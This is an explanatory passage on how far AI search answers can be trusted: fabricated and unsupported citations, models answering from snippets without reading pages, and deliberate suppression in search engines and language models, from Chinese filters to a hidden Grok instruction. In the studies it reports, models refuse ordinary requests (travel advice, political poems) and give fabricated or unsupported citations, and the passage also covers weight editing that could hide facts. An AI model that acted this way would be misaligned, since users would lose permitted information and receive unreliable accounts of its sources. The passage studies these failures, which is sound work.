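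In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake. They found that recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, though some others still did. The court database may still be growing because judges rule months after a filing and because many people use older or weaker models. In a guide for the Singapore Management University library, Tay writes that nearly all these fabrications come from chatbots that write references without looking anything up. An assistant that links to a page it has just retrieved is less likely to invent a reference, though the page may not support its answer.

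### Links that do not open

Some answers give the reader no link to open, including most of Grok's replies in Zhang and colleagues' study. Others link to a subscription page, a login page or an error message.

Dead links are an old problem. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reported in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. It also found that 54% of the Wikipedia pages it sampled had at least one dead link in their references.

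An assistant chooses its links when it answers a question, so most of them should still work then, but more of them will break as a saved answer ages. A page's text can also change while the page stays online, so a reader who finds that it doesn't support the answer can't tell whether the assistant misread it or read an earlier version. A dated archived copy settles this if one exists.

### Sources that do not support the claim

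At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested how often Google's AI Overviews were accurate and how often their links supported them. The newspaper published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

Oumi searched 4,326 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Software saved each overview and the passages it linked to. One language model compared the overview with the benchmark's answer, and another, which Oumi had built for the purpose, checked each claim against the linked passages.

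Between the two rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 and accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The links became less useful, however. According to the article, the share of correct answers that the links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. If 44% of correct answers had full support in February, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported was

$$0.91 \times (1 - 0.56) \approx 0.40$$

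Oumi's direct count is almost the same. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 630 of the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews with usable links, or 39%, passed both tests.

Webb's breakdown also shows that the article misdescribed the 37% and the 56%. They are shares of all answers, not of the correct ones, and they come from only 158 questions for which Oumi had usable links in both rounds.

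| Answers to the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among the correct answers, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%. The sample is small, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

In response to a question about when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the overview's three links led to a Facebook post that gave no opening date, another to an inexact travel blog, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, the overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's page, which listed him.

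An unsupported claim may still be true. The overviews contained about three claims each, and a single unsupported aside was enough to fail an overview that answered the question correctly. Of the individual claims, 67% had support. Oumi also checked claims only against the linked passages, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the pages, and Webb acknowledges that Google may use that other text. This may partly explain why *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, which checked claims against the cited pages, found only 11.0% inconsistent with them.

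The checking software is another source of uncertainty. Webb reports that it made few errors, but on a sample of only 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also sells tools for building such software, so it gains from showing that people need them.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on Google's own corrected version. Wrong answers in the benchmark could distort the accuracy figures, but they don't affect whether a link supports a claim. The objection about unrepresentative questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had failed, and that Oumi didn't test whether ordinary search results would have served people better. Ordinary questions might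 well produce better figures, though the EBU and BBC audit, which used news questions, also found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers.

### Why an assistant misses what its own sources contain

An assistant can cite a page without opening it. Search tools return each result with a snippet, a line or two of text from the page, and the model may answer from the snippets alone. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how often this happens and how it affects the answers.

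Researchers collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club, a company's quarterly revenue or the wording of a drug label. A model that relied on its memory would give the old value, which the researchers could recognise. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. For each fact, they then gave Luna and six configurations of freely downloadable models the same ten search results.

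Searching raised every model's accuracy in judging whether a statement was true by 27 to 42 percentage points, and on plain questions the models were right 86% to 95% of the time. But with its normal search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. With the fixed search results, the share of cases in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b.

| | Outdated answers | Citations that contradict the answer |
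|---|---|---|
| Model opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Model opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These figures combine all the models, so they exaggerate the effect of reading if weaker models also read less. Qwen3-8b, the smallest model, opened the fewest pages and had the most contradictory citations. A further experiment better separates the effect of reading from that of model strength. The researchers gave models 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the claims. When the researchers put the same page directly into its input, it accepted none. For qwen3-8b the number fell only from 16 to 8 out of 49, so supplying the text didn't always prevent the error.

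For the remaining failures, the researchers estimated how strongly three of the models favoured the old and the new club at each layer, or stage of the calculation. In two of the models, the new club was ahead in the later layers until the old one overtook it just before the answer. The retrieved page had strengthened the right answer without weakening the wrong one enough. The researchers didn't alter the calculation to see whether the answer changed, so these estimates don't establish what caused the failures.

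A citation can also support an answer that came from somewhere else. Walters and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model added up to 57% of its citations afterward, to answers it hadn't drawn from the cited documents. The reader can still use such a citation to confirm the claim, but not to learn how the model reached its answer.

Human authors misuse sources too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 references in medical papers against the works they cited. It estimated that 16.9% of the references did not properly support the author's statement and that 8.0% were seriously wrong, with no improvement over the years. Oumi's figure of 33% unsupported claims is about twice as high, but its test was stricter because it considered only the linked passages. Readers of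 a medical paper therefore have good reason to check important references, even if no language model helped write the paper.

### Sources that are wrong

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, showed that a citation can link to a real page that supports the claim and still mislead. He published a blog post about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, in which he ranked himself first. A day later he searched Google for the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The AI-written answer put him at the top of the list and cited his victory. A single post was enough because the query was a data void, a search with few or no other relevant pages. Google called most such examples unrealistic searches.

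An accurate source can also become outdated. Walters and colleagues asked Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A reader who clicked the link would have found an official company page that supported the answer, and the only sign of the error would have been the page's date.

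The choice of sources therefore matters as much as whether the assistant reads them. Of the websites Zhang and colleagues collected, 38% appeared in both the assistants' answers and the search engines' results, and 37% only in the assistants' answers. Where the two overlapped, the assistants most often cited the site the search engine ranked first. All the assistants except ChatGPT also tended to cite sites with fewer visitors.

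Someone who uses both tools will see more sources than someone who uses one, but the sources the assistants chose weren't more credible. Zhang and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores media outlets for accuracy and openness. Most assistants scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest. Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations. Bing scored highest, but 28% of its rated links led to bing.com, so part of its lead reflects the rating of its own site. The ratings don't cover most courts, statistical offices or scientific journals, so the comparison can't show which tool is better at finding primary sources.

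In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time, and inaccurate ones cited it 7% of the time. The difference is small, so a link to Facebook is only a weak sign that an overview is wrong.

### What a primary source provides

A published primary source has a fixed text, so two people who disagree about it can look at the same sentence. Google, however, may generate a different AI Overview for the same query seconds later, and one version may be right and the other wrong.

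A primary source also has an author who is accountable for it. When an American listed company changes its chief executive, it must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, and a false report can bring penalties. Walters and colleagues treated these filings as authoritative for changes of senior officers and did not look for a second source. Google, by contrast, tells users under each AI Overview that AI can make mistakes and that they should double-check.

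The third advantage is independence from the tool that supplied the answer. Pratik Verma, who runs a company that helps others use AI, told The New York Times never to trust one source and always to compare it with another. That advice works only if the sources can be wrong separately. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 10% of the questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about a given question is

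$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and both take their answer from the same web page, such as a Wikipedia article, the chance that the answer is wrong stays close to 10%. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that it is right. A court judgment or company filing doesn't depend on either assistant, so it can expose an error that they share.

Because a primary source is independent of the assistant, it can also show readers what a summary left out. A reader who opens the Nobel Committee's announcement about Liu Xiaobo sees his prison sentence, whether or not the summary mentioned it. But the check is not fully independent if the assistant chose the document, because the assistant may have left out another one that contradicts it.

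### How primary sources fail

The person who originates a claim can be mistaken or make it up. Germain's blog post is the primary source for his invented victory in South Dakota. The brief in the Castel case is a primary source for what the lawyers argued, although the cases it cited didn't exist. Finding the origin of a claim shows who made it and in what words, but the reader still has to ask whether that person was in a position to know and whether they had a reason to mislead.

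Many primary sources are also biased or incomplete. A company's announcement of a new chief executive may leave out why the old one left. A single clinical trial can be accurate about its own patients but unrepresentative of everyone else, which is why doctors rely on reviews that combine many trials. On such questions, a careful secondary source is more reliable than any one of the documents it draws on.

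Some documents are hard to interpret. Walters and colleagues found that questions about drug labels required reading long sections and often understanding complex medicine. Search snippets contained the current wording for only 5 of their 62 facts from drug labels, compared with 34 of 47 facts about athletes. Laws can be harder still, because the relevant rule may be in another document. The 72-hour deadline in Alrajeh's questions about Saudi data protection appears only in the implementing regulations, so someone who looked for it in the law itself might wrongly conclude that there was no deadline.

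Primary sources can also disappear or change. The dead links that Pew counted include links to originals, and an authority may revise a document without changing its web address. Walters and colleagues had to compare the current version of a drug label with an archived one, sentence by sentence, to find out what had changed. Readers can be sure they are checking the same text only if they know which version was used and can still retrieve it.

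### Whether people check

When Walters and colleagues asked a question and requested sources, 33 citations accompanied outdated answers, and 27 of those led to pages that contradicted the answer. Only 6 of the 694 citations that accompanied up-to-date answers led to contradicting pages. A reader who opened the links would therefore have discovered most of the outdated answers, but few readers open them.

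Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults who agreed to share them. The records covered 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of them produced an AI summary.

| Share of visits to a results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| User clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| User clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
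| User ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Google shows them more often for long queries and for questions, which may be easier to answer on the results page. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which had summaries, so it may have misclassified some searches. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it may be slightly low because Pew collected at most three links from each summary. Not clicking is also reasonable when little depends on the answer, and a user can check a claim by searching again.

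The Reuters Institute's newer survey suggests that people check more, at least those who use chatbots for news, but it relies on what respondents say they do.

People with a professional duty to check references often don't. Tay describes a survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% of whom copied ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past the moderators of arXiv, who don't systematically examine reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions, after reviewers and editors had another chance to notice them. When Topaz's group completed its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in which it found fabricated references, according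 to Retraction Watch.

Zhao and colleagues found that the invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and that most of the other references in those papers were real. Someone who checks two or three references in a long list will therefore probably find that they exist, and may trust the rest. If one reference in 50 is false, checking three at random will miss it 94% of the time.

### Using an assistant to find primary sources

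A defender of assistants can reply that they lead people to primary sources faster than a list of links does. Someone who doesn't know the name of a law, or which agency publishes a statistic, can describe what they need in ordinary words. The assistant can turn that description into several searches and name the document to open.

Some evidence supports this. Pew Research Center found that American government websites made up 6% of the sources in AI summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than the search engines did, while the search engines favoured outlets such as CNN and USA Today. News agencies often supply the reports that other outlets reprint, so a link to one can take the reader closer to the origin of a story.

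The advantage in government links is smaller than it looks, because summaries contain fewer links. If a summary has 4.3 links and a page of search results has 10.3, the averages in Zhang and colleagues' study, Pew's percentages imply

$$4.3 \times 0.06 \approx 0.26 \qquad\qquad 10.3 \times 0.02 \approx 0.21$$

or about one government link in every four summaries and one in every five results pages. This is a rough calculation from two studies with different queries, but it suggests that the main gain is in precision. The reader has fewer links to sort through, and about as many lead to a government source. Many government pages are also summaries themselves, and neither study counted primary sources or timed how long people took to reach one.

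The reply is most convincing for people who intend to open the document, such as a lawyer looking for a judgment. Most users stop at the summary, so a better link makes no difference to them. A list of search results doesn't make people read carefully either, but it doesn't give them a finished answer to stop at.

The experiment on athletes' clubs suggests that a capable model makes far fewer mistakes when given the right page than when it has to find the page itself. A reader can therefore open the judgment or drug label, give the text to an assistant, ask which passage answers the question, and read that passage in the original. This takes longer than reading an AI Overview, but the reader chooses the source and can easily spot a misquotation.

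## How information is deliberately withheld in search engines and in language models

Readers can check an answer against a document only if they can find the document, and sometimes someone has deliberately made it hard to find. A government may order a search engine to hide a page, or a company may train a model not to discuss a subject. The user then gets incomplete search results or a poor answer, which ordinary failures can also cause.

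### What counts as suppression

Suppression is the deliberate withholding of true information, so the same false or missing answer can be suppression or an innocent error, depending on what somebody intended. For example, if a model calls Liu Xiaobo a scientist because its training text hardly mentioned him, the answer is an innocent error, but it is suppression if the developer trained the model not to describe him correctly.

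Sometimes the people who deliberately withhold information have no part in building the tool. Censors may have deleted pages about Liu years before a developer collected text for training. The developer's model then has little information about him, even though the developer did not intend to hide anything.

A model that openly refuses a request for safety reasons also withholds true information on purpose. It may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, under a rule that its developer has published. People don't usually call this suppression, because the user knows the model is withholding something and can read and dispute the rule. But withholding information under a published rule can still be suppression if users can't tell when the rule applies. China's regulations on generative AI, which Pan and Xu summarise, are public and forbid content "harming the nation's image". Someone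 who gets a vague answer about a dissident may not know that the regulations affected it.

Editorial ranking is harder to separate from suppression, because every ranking puts some true pages where few people will see them, and both can produce the same list of results. A search engine may lower a page because few other sites link to it, which is a judgment about how useful the page is, or because a minister dislikes what it reveals, which is suppression even if the page still appears in the results.

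### Removals under the right to be forgotten

People can agree on the facts of a removal and still disagree about whether it is suppression. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction held to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their own name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, or has become so over time. This is known as the "right to be forgotten".

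The right to be forgotten covers only searches that include the person's name. The newspaper could keep its pages online, and a search engine can still show such pages for other queries. The search engine also has to consider the public's interest in the information, which is greater if the person has a role in public life. In 2019 the same court held that European law doesn't require a search engine to remove the links worldwide, so a search from another continent may still show them.

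Defenders of the right to be forgotten say that a debt settled long ago shouldn't be the first thing an employer learns about somebody. Critics object that it makes a private company decide, mostly out of public view, which accurate reports are easy to find. These removals are suppression by the definition above, because the search engine deliberately keeps accurate links from people who search for the name, but that doesn't make them wrong. A law openly authorises them, courts can review them, and they protect private people more than governments. However, an official who wanted to hide a record of misconduct would ask for the same kind of removal, so much depends on how well the search engine judges the public interest.

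### How search engines hide pages, and the traces they leave

| Method | What the search engine does | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | leaves a page or website out of the results, for everyone, for one country or for certain queries | a removal notice, or nothing |
| Demotion | ranks a page lower | nothing, unless they read far down the list |
| Hard keyword blocking | returns no results for queries that contain certain words | an empty page, sometimes with a notice |
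| Soft keyword blocking | returns results only from approved sources | an ordinary-looking page of official sources |

Delisting can leave a useful public record. When Google removes a link after a copyright complaint, it normally puts a notice at the bottom of the results page, with a link to the complaint in Lumen. Lumen, which began in the early 2000s as Chilling Effects, is a public database of removal demands sent in by Google and other companies that receive them. Readers can look up who complained and on what grounds, and often which page the complaint concerned. But companies contribute voluntarily, so Lumen may have no record of a demand that was made, and they omit or black out parts of some demands they do send.

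Google's notice about the right to be forgotten is much less informative. It appears on European searches for most people's names and says that Google may have removed some results, whether or not it has. Google keeps the notice vague on purpose, because if it appeared only after a removal, anyone who saw it would know that the person had asked for one.

Search engines usually give no notice when they demote a site. In 2012 Google announced that it would rank websites lower if it received many valid copyright complaints about them. The policy was public, but someone looking at a results page could not tell which sites it had pushed down. Comparing the page with another search engine's results doesn't show whether a site was demoted, since two engines rank pages differently even when neither has deliberately demoted anything.

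### Keyword blocking in China

Keyword blocking is best documented in China, where the government holds companies responsible for what appears on their platforms. *Missing Links* (2023), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined eight services: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, four social media sites and the shopping site Jingdong. It found more than 60,000 rules that hid some or all of the results for queries containing particular words. Some rules applied only to queries containing a combination of words, such as the Chinese for "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping".

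Citizen Lab's shorter guide to the findings, *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), distinguishes these rules from ordinary delisting, in which a search engine such as Google might remove a single page that is illegal in the user's country. A keyword rule affects every page that matches the query, including pages that nobody has complained about or written yet. Under soft blocking, the user sees only Chinese government websites and state-aligned media, and may conclude that nobody else has covered the subject.

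An empty results page may mean that the search engine censored the query or that nothing matched. To tell the difference, the researchers used queries that should always return something. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the text they suspected was censored. Many pages contain "microsoft", so an empty page meant that the other text had triggered a rule. A 2006 test by Reporters Without Borders was less conclusive. It manually searched for six terms on several search engines and compared how closely the top ten results followed the Chinese government's position, but an engine can return fewer critical pages without censoring anything.

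Even real censorship can have a different reason from the obvious one. A journalist noticed that the social network Weibo was restricting searches for "potato", and Citizen Lab traced the restriction to the letters "pot", a slang word for marijuana. The restriction had looked political because "little potato" is a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and the journalist noticed it after Trudeau had a heated public exchange with Xi Jinping in 2022.

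Weibo's notices also became rarer. In 2014 a researcher named Ng tested 2,429 politically sensitive terms there and found that 693 produced a censorship notice. Some months later, most of the 693 no longer produced the notice but still returned nothing. Weibo may have begun blocking these searches without showing a notice, or it may have stopped blocking them but continued to delete the posts. Citizen Lab's later findings suggest that both could be true.

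Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Bing applied them only to users in mainland China, so someone could have detected them by repeating a search from abroad. The other seven services applied their rules to everyone, so searching from another location would not reveal them.

These counts describe 2023, and companies change their rules in response to the news. The same practice has since turned up in translation software. Lantern, which makes tools for getting around internet blocks, summarises *Lost in Translation*, a 2024 paper on five translation services available in China. The paper reports 11,634 rules that made the services leave out content, and only Alibaba's service displayed any message when this happened.

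### Where suppression can enter a language model

A search engine can hide a page at only a few points, but a language model goes through more stages before a user reads its reply, and somebody can withhold information at each stage.

| Stage | What somebody does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | removes text on a subject, or fills the web with one version of it | a fluent answer that is one-sided, vague or wrong |
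| Removal of learned facts | alters the weights of a finished model | a plausible wrong answer, or a reply that the model doesn't know |
| Fine-tuning | trains the model to prefer refusals or approved answers | a refusal, a change of subject or an official account |
| Hidden instructions | tells the model to avoid a subject or a source | an ordinary answer with something missing |
| Filter on the question | stops the question before the model replies | a refusal or an error message |
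| Filter on the search | stops the reply before or after the assistant retrieves pages | a refusal, usually without the pages |
| Filter on the output | stops or replaces a reply while the model is writing it | an answer that breaks off or disappears |

The least familiar way to withhold information is to remove a fact that a language model has learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) showed that changing the weights in one layer of a model could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The aim was to find where models store facts, but someone who wanted to hide a fact could use the same method to replace a true answer with a false one. Making a model forget a whole body of text is harder and often damages its other abilities.

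Fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, is a more obvious way to withhold information, because developers already use it to make models decline dangerous requests. The same procedure can teach a model to decline questions about a dissident. Chinese developers have a strong reason to do this. Pan and Xu explain that providers must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, and that regulators have checked whether models give "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions.

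### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer, by controlling what people in the country publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in six linked studies, five of them about China (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature, 2026).

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents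 came from a known government or news site, so excluding official websites would not have removed most of them.

Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so in 2023 and 2024 the researchers tested the developers' models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether it completed them. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training text included this material. Messing, one of the researchers, has since reported that newer models complete such phrases substantially more often.

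The next study tested cause and effect by further training copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training text, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a reply more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China was a democratic country, while a copy trained on the same number of ordinary web documents replied that it was an autocratic state.

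To test this prediction on commercial models, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the replies without knowing which was which, and judged the reply to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the reply to the Chinese question about half the time. The difference also appeared in several other models and with questions that real users had asked. In a final study of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's language if the press there was less free.

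The training experiment is good evidence that state media can change what a model writes, but the evidence about commercial models is weaker. The questions on other subjects show that replies in Chinese aren't more favourable about everything, but people who write in Chinese may think better of China's government for reasons other than state media. The researchers accept that each study has other possible explanations and base their conclusion on all six together. They also measured how favourable the replies were, which doesn't establish whether the replies left out facts.

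Waight and colleagues believe that this influence on models has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote its scripts to control what people read in newspapers, and developers collected the articles along with the rest of the web. The researchers fear that governments will now start to publish material to influence models.

### The instruction to Grok

A provider can change a model's answers most quickly by editing its hidden instructions, because this requires no training. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

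Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk was not involved, and called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. When Fortune, Nolan's magazine, asked Grok the question, it replied that Musk did amplify disinformation.

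Users had read the instruction themselves, but the explanation of who added it and why depends on xAI's word. Even if that explanation is right, this was suppression, because an employee deliberately kept a class of sources out of the answers. The explanation only moves responsibility from the company to one person, and it means that one person could make such a change without approval.

Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because xAI lets users see Grok's instructions. That is a fair point about detection. If the instructions had been secret, users would have seen ordinary answers that cited other sources, and could have attributed the difference to how the assistant ranks pages.

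### Filters in five Chinese services

Training and instructions don't control a model completely, so a provider that faces penalties for forbidden content may add separate software that blocks questions or replies. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for such filters in five chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese censorship, and in March 2025 they put each question to every chatbot five times in each of English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They recorded what appeared on the screen and the data the service sent to the browser, which sometimes contained an answer the user never saw.

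| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | output |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | output |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | output |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | question |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | question |

(The 240 are the 80 questions in three versions.)

A filter on the question compares the user's words with forbidden material before the model replies. It gave the same result in all five attempts in every service except Baidu-Chat, which hardly used it. Four of the services blocked questions in both forms of Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what "May 35th" means. "May 35th" is a coded reference to 4 June, the date of the massacre.

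Output filters were much less consistent. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked a reply to one version of a question, only 29 recurred in all five attempts. The filter reacts to the model's wording, which varies between attempts. For example, DeepSeek regularly blocked its own replies about who leads China because a correct reply contains Xi Jinping's name.

Three of the services also blocked some questions after finding relevant web pages. Kimi did so 121 times. Excluding questions it blocked at the start, DeepSeek answered 88% of questions when it did not search and only 22% when it completed a search. The retrieved pages may have brought forbidden material into its replies, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly when the question was sensitive.

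What the user saw depended on the service. Qwen could display an answer and then replace it with a warning. In one case it sent the browser a full reply naming Xi Jinping, while the screen showed a message about a connection problem and inappropriate content. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent a complete answer but displayed only a word or two of it, which users could mistake for a technical fault. When DeepSeek blocked a question, it displayed a polite refusal instead of a warning. The researchers could distinguish this from a refusal by the model only by reading the page's underlying data.

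DeepSeek's records are unusually direct evidence of suppression, because the service recorded "content_filter" as the reason when its filter stopped a reply. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such label, so the researchers relied on other signs, such as pop-up messages suggesting a new subject. The percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet a filter, because the questions were meant to trigger one. The researchers also left out whatever the models had learned to avoid in training, and the services have changed since.

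### The same 145 questions put to Chinese and foreign models

Pan and Xu studied the models without most of these outer filters, by sending questions directly to the models instead of through a chat page. Their 145 questions about Chinese politics came from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports on China between 2015 and 2022, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested four models from China and five from the United States, some in 2023 and some in 2025. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, which makes 14,500 replies per model in each language. (Ernie Bot, Baidu's model, completed fewer and received questions only in Chinese.)

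| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The difference in refusals is very large. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter replies, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. The difference in accuracy doesn't hold for every Chinese model. BaiChuan and ChatGLM fall within the range of the American models, but DeepSeek gave at least twice as many completely inaccurate replies as any GPT model.

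Pan and Xu found three patterns in the inaccurate replies. In refutation, the model disputes the question. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, a campaigner for democracy, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In avoidance, the model replies at length but leaves out the main point. A reply to a question about internet censorship described how the government manages the internet lawfully, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In fabrication, the model makes up information, as in the reply that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

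None of these replies proves by itself that anyone intended it. Pan and Xu note that completely inaccurate answers can also be hallucinations. Their count of refusals may also include some replies where the model lacked the information, because they identified refusals by phrases that included "I don't know" as well as "sorry" and "I cannot".

They therefore tested explanations other than government rules. If the cause were simply Chinese training text, with its gaps and official phrasing, a model should do much better when asked in English. All the models refused less often in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between the Chinese and American models.

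Pan and Xu also compared the two groups of models on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that the censored search engine Baidu covers openly. The groups differed much less on these, both in how often they refused and in how much they wrote. If Chinese developers simply had less money or skill, or built more cautious products, their models should have done badly on these questions too.

The second comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of deliberate training from those of gaps in the data. The subjects that a developer has most reason to avoid are also those that censors have removed from the Chinese web, so either would make answers to the sensitive questions worse. But gaps in the data are a weaker explanation for refusals, because a model with little information about a subject tends to guess, and these models often declined to answer.

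The timing of the models' release is also consistent with government influence. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the new regulations took effect on 15 August 2023. But ChatGLM was developed at a university, which may be why it was less restricted. Pan and Xu conclude only that the other explanations can't account for the whole difference. They stress that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

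Withholding information can affect people who have no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. In manual tests, they also found that some questions led Ernie Bot to suggest a change of subject and then erase the conversation.

### Requests to criticise governments

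Models from American companies also treat some governments more gently than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of eight American models and two from DeepSeek. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked each model in March 2026 for a protest flyer and a satirical poem about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of those laws applies.

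| Model | Refused, places without enforced laws | Refused, places with enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

On average, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were more than twice as likely to refuse criticism of restrictive governments, as Fortune (2026) reported, but this was not true of every model. Two American models refused nothing, and GPT-5.2 treated both groups of governments almost alike, so an American developer can evidently build a model without this bias.

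The Board says it can't determine the cause, which could be the training data, fine-tuning, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of them. Taiwan complicates the idea that models have absorbed repressive laws. It strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one that enforces such laws. Some models may be avoiding subjects that are controversial for other reasons.

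Concern for the user's safety could also explain part of the difference. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and anyone who hands out a flyer against the king in Thailand risks prison. Consistent with this, models refused flyers more often than poems. But a request in English from Australia gives little reason to assume that the user is in danger, and a provider that wanted to protect users could warn them and still provide the text.

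The test measured whether models would write criticism, not whether they would provide facts. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. But when the Board asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party, the same model mentioned human rights abuses in Xinjiang and Tibet in its written reasoning. The refusals are therefore evidence of unequal treatment, but only weak evidence that the models withhold information from users.

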